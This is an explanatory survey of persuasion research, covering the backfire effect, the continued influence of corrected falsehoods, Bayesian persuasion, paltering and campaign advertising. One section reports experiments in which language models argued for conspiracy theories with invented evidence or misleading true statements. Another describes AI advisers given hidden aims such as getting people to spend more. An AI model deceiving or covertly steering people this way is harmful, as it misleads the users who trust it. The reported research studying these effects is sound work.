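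Later attempts to repeat the experiment mostly confirmed the biased ratings but not the polarisation. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found substantial biased assimilation, as well as polarisation when people reported their own change. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, separated people who moved from a moderate position to a more extreme one from people who began neutral and formed an opinion. They concluded that genuine polarisation happens after people read mixed evidence, but infrequently.

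Guess and Coppock used the original materials, lightly updated, and added the comparison that the 1979 experiment lacked. Some people read two studies in favour of deterrence, some read two against it, and others read a mixture or inconclusive results. Like the Stanford students, those who read one study on each side said they had moved apart. But comparing the randomly assigned groups showed that both supporters and opponents had tended to move towards whatever evidence they had read, so people can evidently be influenced by a study even when they call it weak.

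### Motivated reasoning

Many psychologists and political scientists attribute results like the biased ratings to motivated reasoning. According to *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021), a book on political persuasion, most versions of the theory hold that people have both accuracy goals, the desire to be right, and directional goals, the desire to reach a particular conclusion. When directional goals are stronger, people argue hard against unwelcome evidence, accept welcome evidence easily and seek out sources they expect to agree with.

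Flynn, Nyhan and Reifler, in *The Nature and Origins of Misperceptions*, argue that false political beliefs typically stem from this kind of reasoning. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has suggested that such reasoning may even benefit the individual. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose them their friends' respect.

People with different starting beliefs would often respond differently to the same evidence even if none of them wanted a particular conclusion to be true. Suppose a newspaper reports that a senator took a bribe, and the senator's supporters doubt the story while opponents believe it. The supporters may be protecting someone they like. But they probably also thought the senator more honest than opponents did, and trusted the newspaper less, before the story appeared. Either belief would be a reason to find the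 story less likely. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to change what people want to be true without changing what they already believe or whom they trust, which is very difficult. A person's starting belief may also be the product of earlier wishful thinking.

*Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) reports that paying people for correct answers typically narrows the gap between what Democrats and Republicans say they believe. This may be because partisans know the truth but normally give survey answers that favor their side. But payment could also make people think harder or guess differently, and studies disagree on whether it makes their answers more accurate. On the most prominent disputes, payment reduces false answers only modestly, so most people who give false answers probably believe them.

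Carelessness may explain some errors that look like partisan loyalty. Nyhan cites experiments in which people who had to deliberate believed fewer false headlines than people who answered at once. If partisans mainly used their intelligence to defend their side, thinking longer would not reliably reduce their errors. But headlines are short and easy to skim, and people may reason more defensively about a detailed article on an issue they care about.

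### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

People who argue hard enough against unwelcome evidence might end up with more reasons for their belief than they had before. Researchers call this a backfire effect, in which contrary evidence supposedly strengthens the original belief. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues mentioned "boomerangs" among voters in the 1940s, but the idea became famous after Nyhan and another political scientist, Jason Reifler, published five experiments in 2010.

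Their participants, undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest, read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some articles also contained a correction. In one article, President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq in words that could suggest the country had possessed weapons of mass destruction. The correction described an official report that had found no stockpiles or active programme. Of the conservatives who read the correction, 64% agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 32% of those who did not read it.

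Only 33 conservatives took part in that experiment. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a modified version a few months later, the correction made conservatives less likely to hold the false belief. They found a second backfire effect among conservatives, on whether Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. They also tested a false belief more common among liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research. The correction didn't persuade liberals, but it didn't strengthen their belief either. The backfire effect appeared in two of the five experiments.

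Nyhan says that journalists and other researchers often treated these results as proof that corrections generally do harm. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) points out that if this were true, correcting fake news would be worse than useless, because it would strengthen the beliefs fact-checkers were trying to remove.

Much larger experiments did not support this. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) enrolled more than 10,100 people in five experiments covering 52 issues, deliberately including the polarised subjects on which backfire seemed most likely. No correction reliably produced it. Early in the project, Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported that one of the first 36 issues had shown a backfire effect. This was again the claim about Iraqi weapons, and the effect disappeared with simpler wording. Wood and Porter later tested more than fifty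 corrections in randomised experiments for a book, *False Alarm*, and according to Coppock they found no backfire.

Nyhan and Reifler then worked with Wood and Porter on a study that tested corrections of claims Donald Trump had made about crime. The corrections reduced false beliefs whichever candidate people supported. By 2021 Nyhan had concluded that backfire effects are "extremely rare in practice" and that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate. He also said that corrections work less well on real political disputes than on other subjects, and that published studies may overstate their benefit.

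There are still exceptions. In two studies by Nyhan, Reifler and others, correcting false beliefs about vaccines made people already wary of vaccination say they were less likely to vaccinate. Another researcher found that some ways of presenting climate change had the opposite of the intended effect on Republicans. These reactions were changes in intentions and policy opinions, so they could occur even in people who accepted the facts.

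Averages can also hide a few people whose opinions move against the evidence, so Guess and Coppock say that experiments can demonstrate backfire but can never rule it out for everyone. They looked for indirect signs of it by checking whether evidence made opinions more spread out. It did not in their gun control study, and there was little sign that it did in their capital punishment study. Opinions did spread out among some people who watched opposing videos on the minimum wage, but that could also happen if everyone moved in the direction of the evidence by different amounts.

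### Why opposed groups move the same way

Guess and Coppock chose subjects they thought had a good chance of producing backfire. They surveyed 2,122 Americans about gun control less than two weeks after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, showing some respondents graphs suggesting that gun laws worked and others graphs suggesting that they didn't. In a second experiment, 1,169 people watched a pair of videos about the minimum wage. A third, on capital punishment, had 686 participants. The last two totals come from *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the published article.

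| What people saw | What changed | Initial opponents of the policy | Initial supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that gun laws do not work | Support for stricter gun laws | −3 points | −7 points |
| Two videos for a higher minimum wage, rather than one on each side | Minimum wage they wanted | +$0.60 | +$1.40 |
| Two videos against it, rather than one on each side | Minimum wage they wanted | −$0.70 | −$1.70 |
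| Two studies finding that the death penalty deters crime, rather than two finding the opposite | Belief that it deters crime (1 to 7) | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| The same studies | Support for the death penalty (1 to 7) | +0.2 | +0.7 |

Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the information. The exception was a tiny change in a combined measure of gun policy preferences, which hardly moved in response to anything. Only 11 estimates were statistically significant, and the 3-point fall among opponents of gun control was among those too small to distinguish from zero. Even so, so many estimates in the direction of the information are very unlikely to be due to chance.

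Coppock calls this pattern persuasion in parallel. In his account, opposed groups start far apart, and the same argument moves them in the same direction by about the same small amount. An opinion article, a video advertisement or a summary of research typically shifts opinion by around five percentage points. He argues that earlier theorists mistook people's dislike of a message for a failure to be influenced by it.

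One of Coppock's examples is an article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, in favour of replacing the American tax system with a flat tax of 14.5%. Coppock and two colleagues gave it to some members of an online panel and measured support on a seven-point scale. Republicans who read it were 1.13 points more favourable than Republicans who did not, and Democrats were 0.54 points more favourable. Among journalists, lawyers, congressional staff and others who work around government, the effects were 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats. On average, neither party moved against the proposal, but the effect was about twice as large among Republicans as among Democrats. Coppock accepts that the effects are not always identical. The claim that both parties move in the same direction is better supported than the claim that they move by "about the same amount".

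He makes an exception for messages that mainly show people which side their own group is on. When Americans learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republican voters usually come to favour it more and Democratic voters to favour it less. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because people can treat the party's endorsement as evidence for or against the bill depending on whether they share the party's aims.

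When an argument moves two groups in the same direction by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change. If it raises support for a policy from 20% to 25% in a group that mostly opposes it and from 70% to 75% in a group that mostly favors it, it has persuaded some people in both, but the groups are still 50 percentage points apart. Coppock thinks such gaps come mainly from these group signals and from the different information each side sees, rather than from an inability to learn.

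These results are reassuring about people's willingness to listen, but the same openness that lets them accept a correction also leaves them vulnerable to convincing forgeries. The gun control graphs were attributed to an academic article that did not exist, and the capital punishment studies were invented too, so participants who moved "in the direction of the evidence" were moving towards fabrications.

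### Why attitudes can survive corrected facts

In the capital punishment experiment, evidence changed opponents' belief about deterrence by one point but their support for the death penalty by only about 0.2 points. This makes sense if they opposed executions mainly because they thought them cruel or feared killing an innocent person. For some of them, deterrence may never have been an important consideration.

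People can also keep an opinion without denying the facts that challenge it. Nyhan describes studies in which partisans learned the same information about conditions in the country but disagreed about who was to blame. A government's supporters might accept that unemployment has risen but blame a world recession, while its opponents blame the government. Other participants changed their answers but said they distrusted the information.

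Nyhan argues that many people accept a false claim because it suits an opinion they already hold, so correcting the claim leaves the causes of that opinion in place. A voter who disliked a politician for years before hearing about an invented scandal will probably still dislike them after a correction. Votes are even harder to change, because a voter who stops trusting a candidate on one subject may still prefer that candidate to the alternative.

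Attitudes do sometimes change when people's factual beliefs change. Nyhan cites research in which people who came to believe more strongly in human-caused climate change also became more supportive of action against it. Results vary by topic, and researchers cannot yet predict when correcting a factual belief will change attitudes.

### The warehouse fire

A false claim about an event can also keep affecting how people reason about that event after the claim has been corrected. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and the standard demonstration uses an imaginary warehouse fire. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, had 64 students read 13 short messages from the fire's investigation. Most of the students read in the fifth message that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders, and in a later message that this was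 wrong and the closet had been empty. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

Ten minutes after a first memory test, the students answered questions such as why the fire had been particularly intense. Johnson and Seifert counted the answers that fitted a story of carelessly stored paint and gas. Students in the control group gave an average of 1.3 such answers. Those who had read the false message and its correction gave 3.5 or 4.0, depending on when the correction came. More than 90% of the students in each corrected group remembered the correction, so forgetting does not explain the difference.

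The timing of the correction made no significant difference. Some students read it immediately after the false message, before they had learned anything about the fire that paint and gas would explain, while others read it seven messages later. If the problem were only that people fail to revise conclusions they have already drawn, an immediate correction should have helped. Johnson and Seifert suggest instead that people return to the discredited detail when they need a cause. Paint and gas, unlike an empty closet, would explain an intense fire with toxic smoke. Alternatively, the detail may come to mind more easily because they have recently read about it.

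Part of the effect may be reasonable. Suppose the first message raised a student's belief that the closet held gas cylinders from 20% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by four. The student might trust the correction slightly less, thinking that somebody must have had a reason to mention the cylinders. If the correction divided the odds by only three, the belief would settle at 25%. A student who fully accepts that the closet was empty but still blames its contents for the fire is harder to defend.

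Johnson and Seifert published a fuller set of experiments in 1994, which became the model for most later work. In *I know It's false* (2023), Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek repeated one of them online with 44 French speakers. Participants divided points among possible explanations. Those who had read the corrected falsehood gave it 21.7 points out of 60, compared with 15.8 in the control group. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in the original experiment. A meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that the continuing influence of corrected falsehoods is generally small and varies with the circumstances.

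In an earlier attempt, Saoirse Connor Desai and Stian Reimers gave their control group a correction without the original falsehood, so those participants learned only that a closet "reportedly" containing paint and gas had been empty. They mentioned paint and gas about as often as people who had read both messages, which made the result hard to interpret. The correction may have fully removed the falsehood's effect on people who read both messages, or it may have introduced the idea to people who had never heard it. The second explanation would be a reason not to publicise obscure rumours in order to deny them.

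Laurent and colleagues recommend two ways to make corrections stronger. One is to repeat them, since the falsehood and the correction seem to compete in memory and people have to recall the correction when it matters. The other is to offer a new cause in place of the one the correction removes. If investigators say that the closet was empty and that an arsonist started the fire, people have another way to explain the fire. A different approach is to warn people before they meet a false claim.

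### How quickly corrections fade

In Coppock's experiments, between a third and a half of the original persuasive effect remained after ten days. The flat tax article's effect lasted better in the online panel, where 80% of it remained among Republicans and 58% among Democrats, but less than half remained among the policy professionals. In the one study that Coppock followed for 30 days, the effect fell during the first ten days and then held steady. This suggests that some people soon return to their old view while others keep the new one, although a single study isn't enough to establish it.

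Corrections of political falsehoods also fade. Nyhan notes that some last for weeks, but that people often drift back to their earlier beliefs or to whatever suits their party. Even a correction with unusually strong evidence and wide publicity can fade. In April 2011, President Barack Obama released his full birth certificate to answer a false rumour that he had been born outside the United States. More Americans then said that he had been born in the country, but by 2012 the share had returned to its earlier level.

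Fading memory is probably only part of the reason. People hear a correction once or twice, but they may hear the false claim for years from politicians and commentators they trust, and each repetition makes it more familiar. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, more than a decade after the government had concluded there were none. Corrections also tend not to reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 US election, only 3% of people who had read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Nyhan therefore puts more hope in discouraging politicians and the media from spreading false claims than in correcting the public afterwards.

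## Misleading people with selected facts and with lies

Without lying, a speaker can steer even someone who reasons perfectly by choosing which facts come to light. Ordinary listeners are easier to steer because they seldom know how the speaker chose the facts. When researchers let AI systems invent evidence, the systems increased some people's belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they reduced other people's. Accurate beliefs fared better when the speaker had to be accurate, when someone corrected the lies afterwards, and when people considered what they would say in public.

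### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines whether a persuader can gain anything from a listener who follows Bayes' rule perfectly and knows what the persuader wants. In its example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks the two possible mistakes are equally bad, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%.

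The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result. If he finds out nothing, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. If he runs a perfect test, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. His best choice is a flawed test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in every seven innocent ones. With 100 defendants, the results are:

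| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Test points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants in the first row are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions, yet she convicts 60%.

The prosecutor has not changed the judge's beliefs on average. She starts out thinking that each defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and ends at 50% for 60 of them and 0% for the other 40, which still averages 30%. Under Bayes' rule, the average would stay at 30% whatever test he chose. He gains because she switches from acquitting to convicting at 50%, so he can choose a test that brings as many defendants as possible just up to that point. He loses nothing on the 40 she now knows to be innocent, because she would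 have acquitted them anyway. If she instead awarded damages in proportion to the chance of guilt, the average award would be the same whatever test he ran.

The judge gains nothing from the investigation. With no evidence, she would acquit everyone and be right 70 times out of 100. With the prosecutor's test, she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which is again 70 correct verdicts out of 100.

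A stricter standard would protect the judge. The largest share of defendants the prosecutor can get convicted is the share who are guilty divided by the certainty she requires, or 30% / 50% = 60%. If he knew that she required 90% certainty, he could get only about 33% convicted, and he would need a much more accurate test. About 97% of her verdicts would then be right.

### What the result depends on

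The prosecutor has to commit to a test before he knows the result, and he cannot hide or distort the result afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow think some real situations come close to this. For example, US prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register clinical trials before enrolling patients if they want to publish in major journals.

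Many other persuaders can leave out results they dislike. A perfectly rational listener would expect this and trust them less. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that against such a listener, no persuader does better than one who can commit to reporting every result. A naive listener is much easier to mislead. If the judge took every report at face value, a prosecutor could repeat a flawed test on each defendant until it pointed to guilt, and report only that result.

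Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, predict that a speaker's commitment can also help the listener learn more when she can't verify the information, and less when she can. Suppose a prosecutor always wants a conviction. If the judge can't verify anything, he will always say "guilty", so she learns something only if he commits to a test. If she can verify evidence, she can treat his silence as a sign that he is hiding something, which puts pressure on him to reveal it. Committing to a vague test relieves that pressure. In practice, people are often not suspicious enough of silence. Earlier experiments described by Wu and Ye (2021) in *Competition in Persuasion* found that listeners were too optimistic about what a speaker had left out.

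The prosecutor must also know how likely the judge thinks guilt is before she hears the evidence. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know this, facing an experienced judge who does. Suppose he designs his test for 30% guilt, but only 20 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The test will implicate those 20 and about 34 innocent defendants, so the judge will think each has a 37% chance of being guilty and convict nobody. A persuader who is unsure what the audience already believes therefore has a reason to offer better evidence.

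The example also leaves out the defence lawyer. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, show that when persuaders want exactly opposite things and can each run their own tests, competition usually leads them to reveal everything, because each can exploit whatever the other leaves vague. A second prosecutor, wanting the same verdict as the first, would not create this pressure. More generally, *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the effect of competition depends on what information each side can produce.

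Wu and Ye tested these ideas on 197 students at the University of Arizona. A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue balls. A "receiver" earned money for guessing the colour correctly, while a "sender" earned money whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender could use a perfect detector, no detector, or a biased one that reported all red balls and 20% of blue balls as red. Senders chose the biased detector 66% of the time. When it reported red, receivers guessed red 86% of the time, as they should according to the theory.

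In other sessions, a second sender earned money when the receiver guessed blue, and could respond to the first sender's report with a detector biased the other way. If the two biased detectors disagree, the chance that the ball is red goes back to 30%, so the receiver should guess blue. The first sender should therefore switch to the perfect detector, but most did not, and the biased detector remained the most common choice. Receivers still guessed correctly 93% of the time, compared with 86% with only one sender. Most of the extra information came from the second sender, and only about a quarter from greater openness by the first.

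These conditions were favourable for competition because the detectors could not lie and every receiver saw both reports. In real disputes, both sides may invent evidence, and many people hear only one side.

### True statements that mislead

Unlike the judge, who knows exactly how the prosecutor designed his test, people in everyday life usually hear a fact without knowing what else the speaker could have told them. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies speakers who exploit this by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Paltering actively encourages a false belief, whereas lying by omission only leaves one uncorrected. In January 1998, for example, President Bill Clinton said of Monica Lewinsky that "there is not a sexual relationship". The statement was technically true because the relationship had ended months earlier.

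To measure how well paltering works, the researchers had 80 students play landowners negotiating face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for the commercial development the buyer planned. The researchers prompted the students to ask about the buyer's plans. Some buyers admitted the plan, others lied that they would build housing, and the rest paltered with replies such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

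| | Buyer told the truth | Buyer paltered | Buyer lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who believed the buyer planned commercial development | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Lowest price sellers would accept, on average | $53.6 million | $46.5 million | $45.2 million |
| Trust in the buyer before learning the truth (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Buyer's honesty, rated after learning the truth (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

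Paltering hid the plan from about nine in ten sellers and lowered the price they would accept by about $7 million. Sellers trusted a buyer who paltered as much as one who told the truth. When they found out about the deception, they rated a palterer's honesty far below a truthful buyer's and became much less willing to negotiate again with a palterer or a liar. No difference between paltering and lying was statistically significant, although an experiment this small could have missed a modest one. In a follow-up, 155 people read about a similar negotiation and rated a buyer who paltered just as unethical as one who lied.

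People seem more willing to palter than to lie. In another experiment by Rogers and colleagues, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. Of those who could choose between the truth and a lie, 55% lied. Of those who could choose between the truth and a misleading true statement, 71% misled the buyer, even though the researchers had given paltering a lower chance of making the sale.

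Francesca Gino, a co-author of the paper, was later accused of fabricating data in other studies, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about who collected the data, three of her four collaborators on the paper said that she was not involved in collecting data for any of these experiments, and the fourth did not know.

Checking each statement for accuracy does not protect against paltering, because every statement is true. The sellers had asked a direct question and received an answer to a different one. Someone who notices this can ask again, which forces the speaker to tell the truth, lie or openly refuse to answer.

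### AI arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A persuader who is willing to lie has even more material to choose from. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that tested how much lying helps. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a large language model, an AI system that writes replies to what people type. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against them usually meant arguing for the truth.

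Three of the experiments used versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The fourth used models that were among the most advanced at the time. The researchers gave the models permission to invent evidence, except in the version with instructions to be truthful.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
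| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the difference between the two directions was small enough to be due to chance. The other three models changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and neither direction had a consistent advantage. When instructed to promote conspiracy theories, a fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people who talked to it.

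In the first experiment, participants who talked to the misleading AI rated its arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information than did participants who heard the case against the theory. Their trust in AI also rose more. This may be partly because participants had picked theories they found somewhat plausible, so an AI that argued against the theory was also challenging their judgement.

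Lying more did not reliably make a model more persuasive. When arguing for conspiracy theories, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 41%, but Claude increased belief in the theories more than Gemini did. The models differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of lying.

Better evidence comes from instructing GPT-4o to be truthful, which cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds without clearly weakening its case against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the model made no real attempt to, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did make an attempt, it was only 64% as effective as the standard model.

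The model still raised belief in the theories somewhat when it couldn't invent evidence. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The model can list true but suspicious-sounding details and leave out the context that explains them. The conversations with the most accurate claims also made people more confident in the theories, even when the model was free to lie.

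Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the AI might have used false information. In a second conversation, an AI then rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief dropped by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This was a better result than in the warehouse-fire experiments, where a discredited claim kept influencing people who remembered the correction. But this correction was immediate and detailed, and the researchers didn't check whether its effect lasted.

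Two other results favoured the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The fourth experiment found a similar pattern. It also asked people to write a mock social media post before and after the conversation. When the AI had argued against the theory, the share who said they would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who said they would post against it rose by 22. When the AI had argued for the theory, no model produced a statistically significant rise in support. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. Nobody published anything, so the result only shows what people said they would do.

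### Whether truth has a natural advantage

True claims usually have more evidence behind them, and people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, so there is good reason to expect truth to be more persuasive. But a liar can use any true fact that helps and make up the rest. In a conversation of five or ten minutes, people usually can't tell real evidence from invented evidence, and a persuader who only wants to win has little reason to stay accurate. AI models tuned to be more persuasive tend to become less accurate.

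*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied more ordinary conversations, in which 1,035 people asked an AI for advice on subjects such as money, work and loneliness. In some conversations the AI had a hidden aim, such as getting the person to spend more. Another AI then rated how truthful each conversation was. These ratings had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (0.004), and most automated tests for manipulative tactics were no better at predicting belief change. The ratings give no sign that honest advice moved people more, but they are only a rough measure of truthfulness because they came from reading the conversations rather than checking the facts.

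On this evidence, a skilled persuader who is free to lie can, on average, move people about as far away from the truth as towards it in a single conversation. The advantages for truth that Costello and colleagues found mostly depended on something other than the listener's judgement, such as a rule the speaker had to follow or a later correction. One exception is that more people moved a long way towards the truth than away from it, which may matter a great deal if those large changes are the ones that alter how people live. All the participants started out unsure, so people who firmly believe or reject a theory might respond differently.

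A listener who can't check anything may not benefit from listening, because under Bayes' rule an argument that would sound just as convincing if the claim were false is no evidence for it. In the conspiracy experiments, researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against a theory, so its confident arguments for a theory were no evidence that the theory was true. People moved in whichever direction it argued. Ignoring every argument would not have been a good defence either, because people who heard the case against their theory generally ended up with more accurate beliefs.

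Even the successful corrections depended on outside help. They came from an AI that participants could check no better than the first one, but by then the researchers, who knew the first AI's instructions, had told participants that it might have deceived them.

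## Campaigns, broadcasters and covert online operations

Advertisements and canvassers' visits shortly before a general election change very few votes. Broadcasters and schools that reach the same people for years have had more influence, mainly where people were already sympathetic or heard no competing message. Covert online operations have produced a lot of material, but researchers have found little evidence that it changed people's politics.

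### Election campaigns

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier studies of American campaigns, most of them field experiments, with nine new ones. The studies measured whether letters, phone calls, home visits and advertisements changed which side people supported. The earlier studies gave these averages, in percentage points:

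| Type of vote and timing | Gain in support | Plausible range (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary election | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

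In the last two months before a general election, contact from campaigns persuaded about one voter in 800 by the best estimate and one in 175 by the most optimistic. Contact earlier in the year seemed to persuade more people, but the effect had disappeared when researchers surveyed voters again later. The clearest evidence of persuasion came from ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a question such as a property tax. Kalla and Broockman also think campaigns persuade people in primaries, where a party's supporters choose its candidate, although the range of plausible effects there includes zero.

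Voters might have thrown the leaflets away, so the new studies used conversations at people's doors. The canvassers came from Working America, a group that campaigns on workers' economic interests. They asked each voter which issue mattered most and then described the candidates' records on it. In the experiments, canvassers also visited a control group but talked about something else, so the comparison included only people who had answered the door. During the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the conversations had no effect on average.

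Poor canvassing doesn't explain this, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. In August 2016 it also raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, but that gain had vanished by election day, and more canvassing in the autumn did not restore it.

Kalla and Broockman suggest two reasons. Most voters in a general election can choose by party, and by the autumn they have already heard most of what a campaign could tell them. The second reason applies even to voters who aren't stubborn, because someone who already knows a candidate's position on abortion learns nothing from a leaflet about it and so, under Bayes' rule, has no reason to change their mind.

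Broockman and Kalla tested this explanation during the 2020 presidential election, in four survey experiments with 113,742 people and 291 messages. Information about Joe Biden persuaded voters more than information about Donald Trump, whom they already knew more about. We would expect this if voters were learning from the messages, but it is harder to explain if they were only defending their party.

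Some campaigns do find persuadable voters. In one state, Working America used its early experiments to decide whom to visit. Kalla and Broockman estimate that this gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race. That estimate is less certain than the others because it came from tracking voters' opinions over time, without random assignment. The evidence is also of little use for judging larger choices, such as a candidate adopting a more popular policy.

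### Political advertising

If an advertisement attracts some people and repels others, large effects could cancel out and leave an average near zero. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for such effects in 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. Over 29 weeks, they showed 34,000 people either a car insurance advertisement or current campaign advertisements, of which they tested 49. The campaign advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

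The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and positive messages, and in closely contested and safe states. Individual experiments sometimes produced large results, as small samples tend to do by chance. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen a few large successes and failures, and theorists might have proposed explanations for them.

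Some advertisements work better than others, though. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* analysed 617 advertisements that 51 campaigns tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. It found small but meaningful differences in how persuasive they were, and common theories of persuasion were of limited use in predicting which would work best. A campaign that can afford to test its advertisements therefore has an advantage over one that relies on its consultants' instincts.

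These experiments measured the effect of one more advertisement on people who had already seen many. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) tested the combined effect of online advertising. The researchers worked with Meta, which removed every political advertisement from the feeds of some randomly chosen participants for six weeks before the 2020 US election. The experiments covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

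Removing the political advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. One reason may be that few of them were designed to change anyone's mind. On Facebook, only 26% of those about the presidential race were meant to persuade, while 46% were meant to raise money, and most were shown to existing supporters of the party that paid for them.

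The experiment leaves the effect on votes uncertain. Allcott and colleagues estimated that the Facebook advertisements improved a party's margin by two votes for every 100 of its supporters who saw them, with a plausible range from just below zero to about four. They could not rule out a gain of 30 votes per $1,000 spent. The economists Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti had earlier estimated a gain of about six votes per $1,000 for television. Since online advertisements are cheap, a campaign might find them worth buying for an effect that even this experiment could not detect.

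### How quickly advertising fades

In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry let the political scientists Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw randomise when his re-election campaign's television advertisements would start in 18 parts of the state and how often they would run. Interviewers telephoned voters every day without mentioning the advertisements.

A week of advertising heavy enough for the average viewer to see about ten ads raised Perry's vote share by 4.73 points. A week later the effect was practically zero (−0.17 points). J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary of the experiment, reports that the heaviest schedule cost about $3 million a week. At that price, moving five points of an electorate of 14 million would mean persuading 700,000 people for less than $5 each, but most of them would soon change back.

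The effect may not always disappear so fast. Washington Monthly (2012) quotes a study of the 2000 presidential campaign in which 50% to 75% of even a large effect was gone within a week, and nearly all of it within two. Advertisements work best early, when voters have heard little, but the effect is unlikely to last until the election. In the final weeks, voters have less time to forget but are harder to persuade.

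### Why small effects can decide close elections

In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. A campaign that reached every voter in the state and persuaded one in 800 would have changed about 7,500 votes. If those voters had switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would have moved by about 15,000. Persuasion can therefore decide an election even when almost no voters can be persuaded.

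The calculation assumes that the other side does nothing. In practice both sides campaign, so their effects partly cancel out, and each may have to spend heavily just to avoid falling behind. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that experiments also overstate campaigns' effects because they isolate a message from the noise of a real election.

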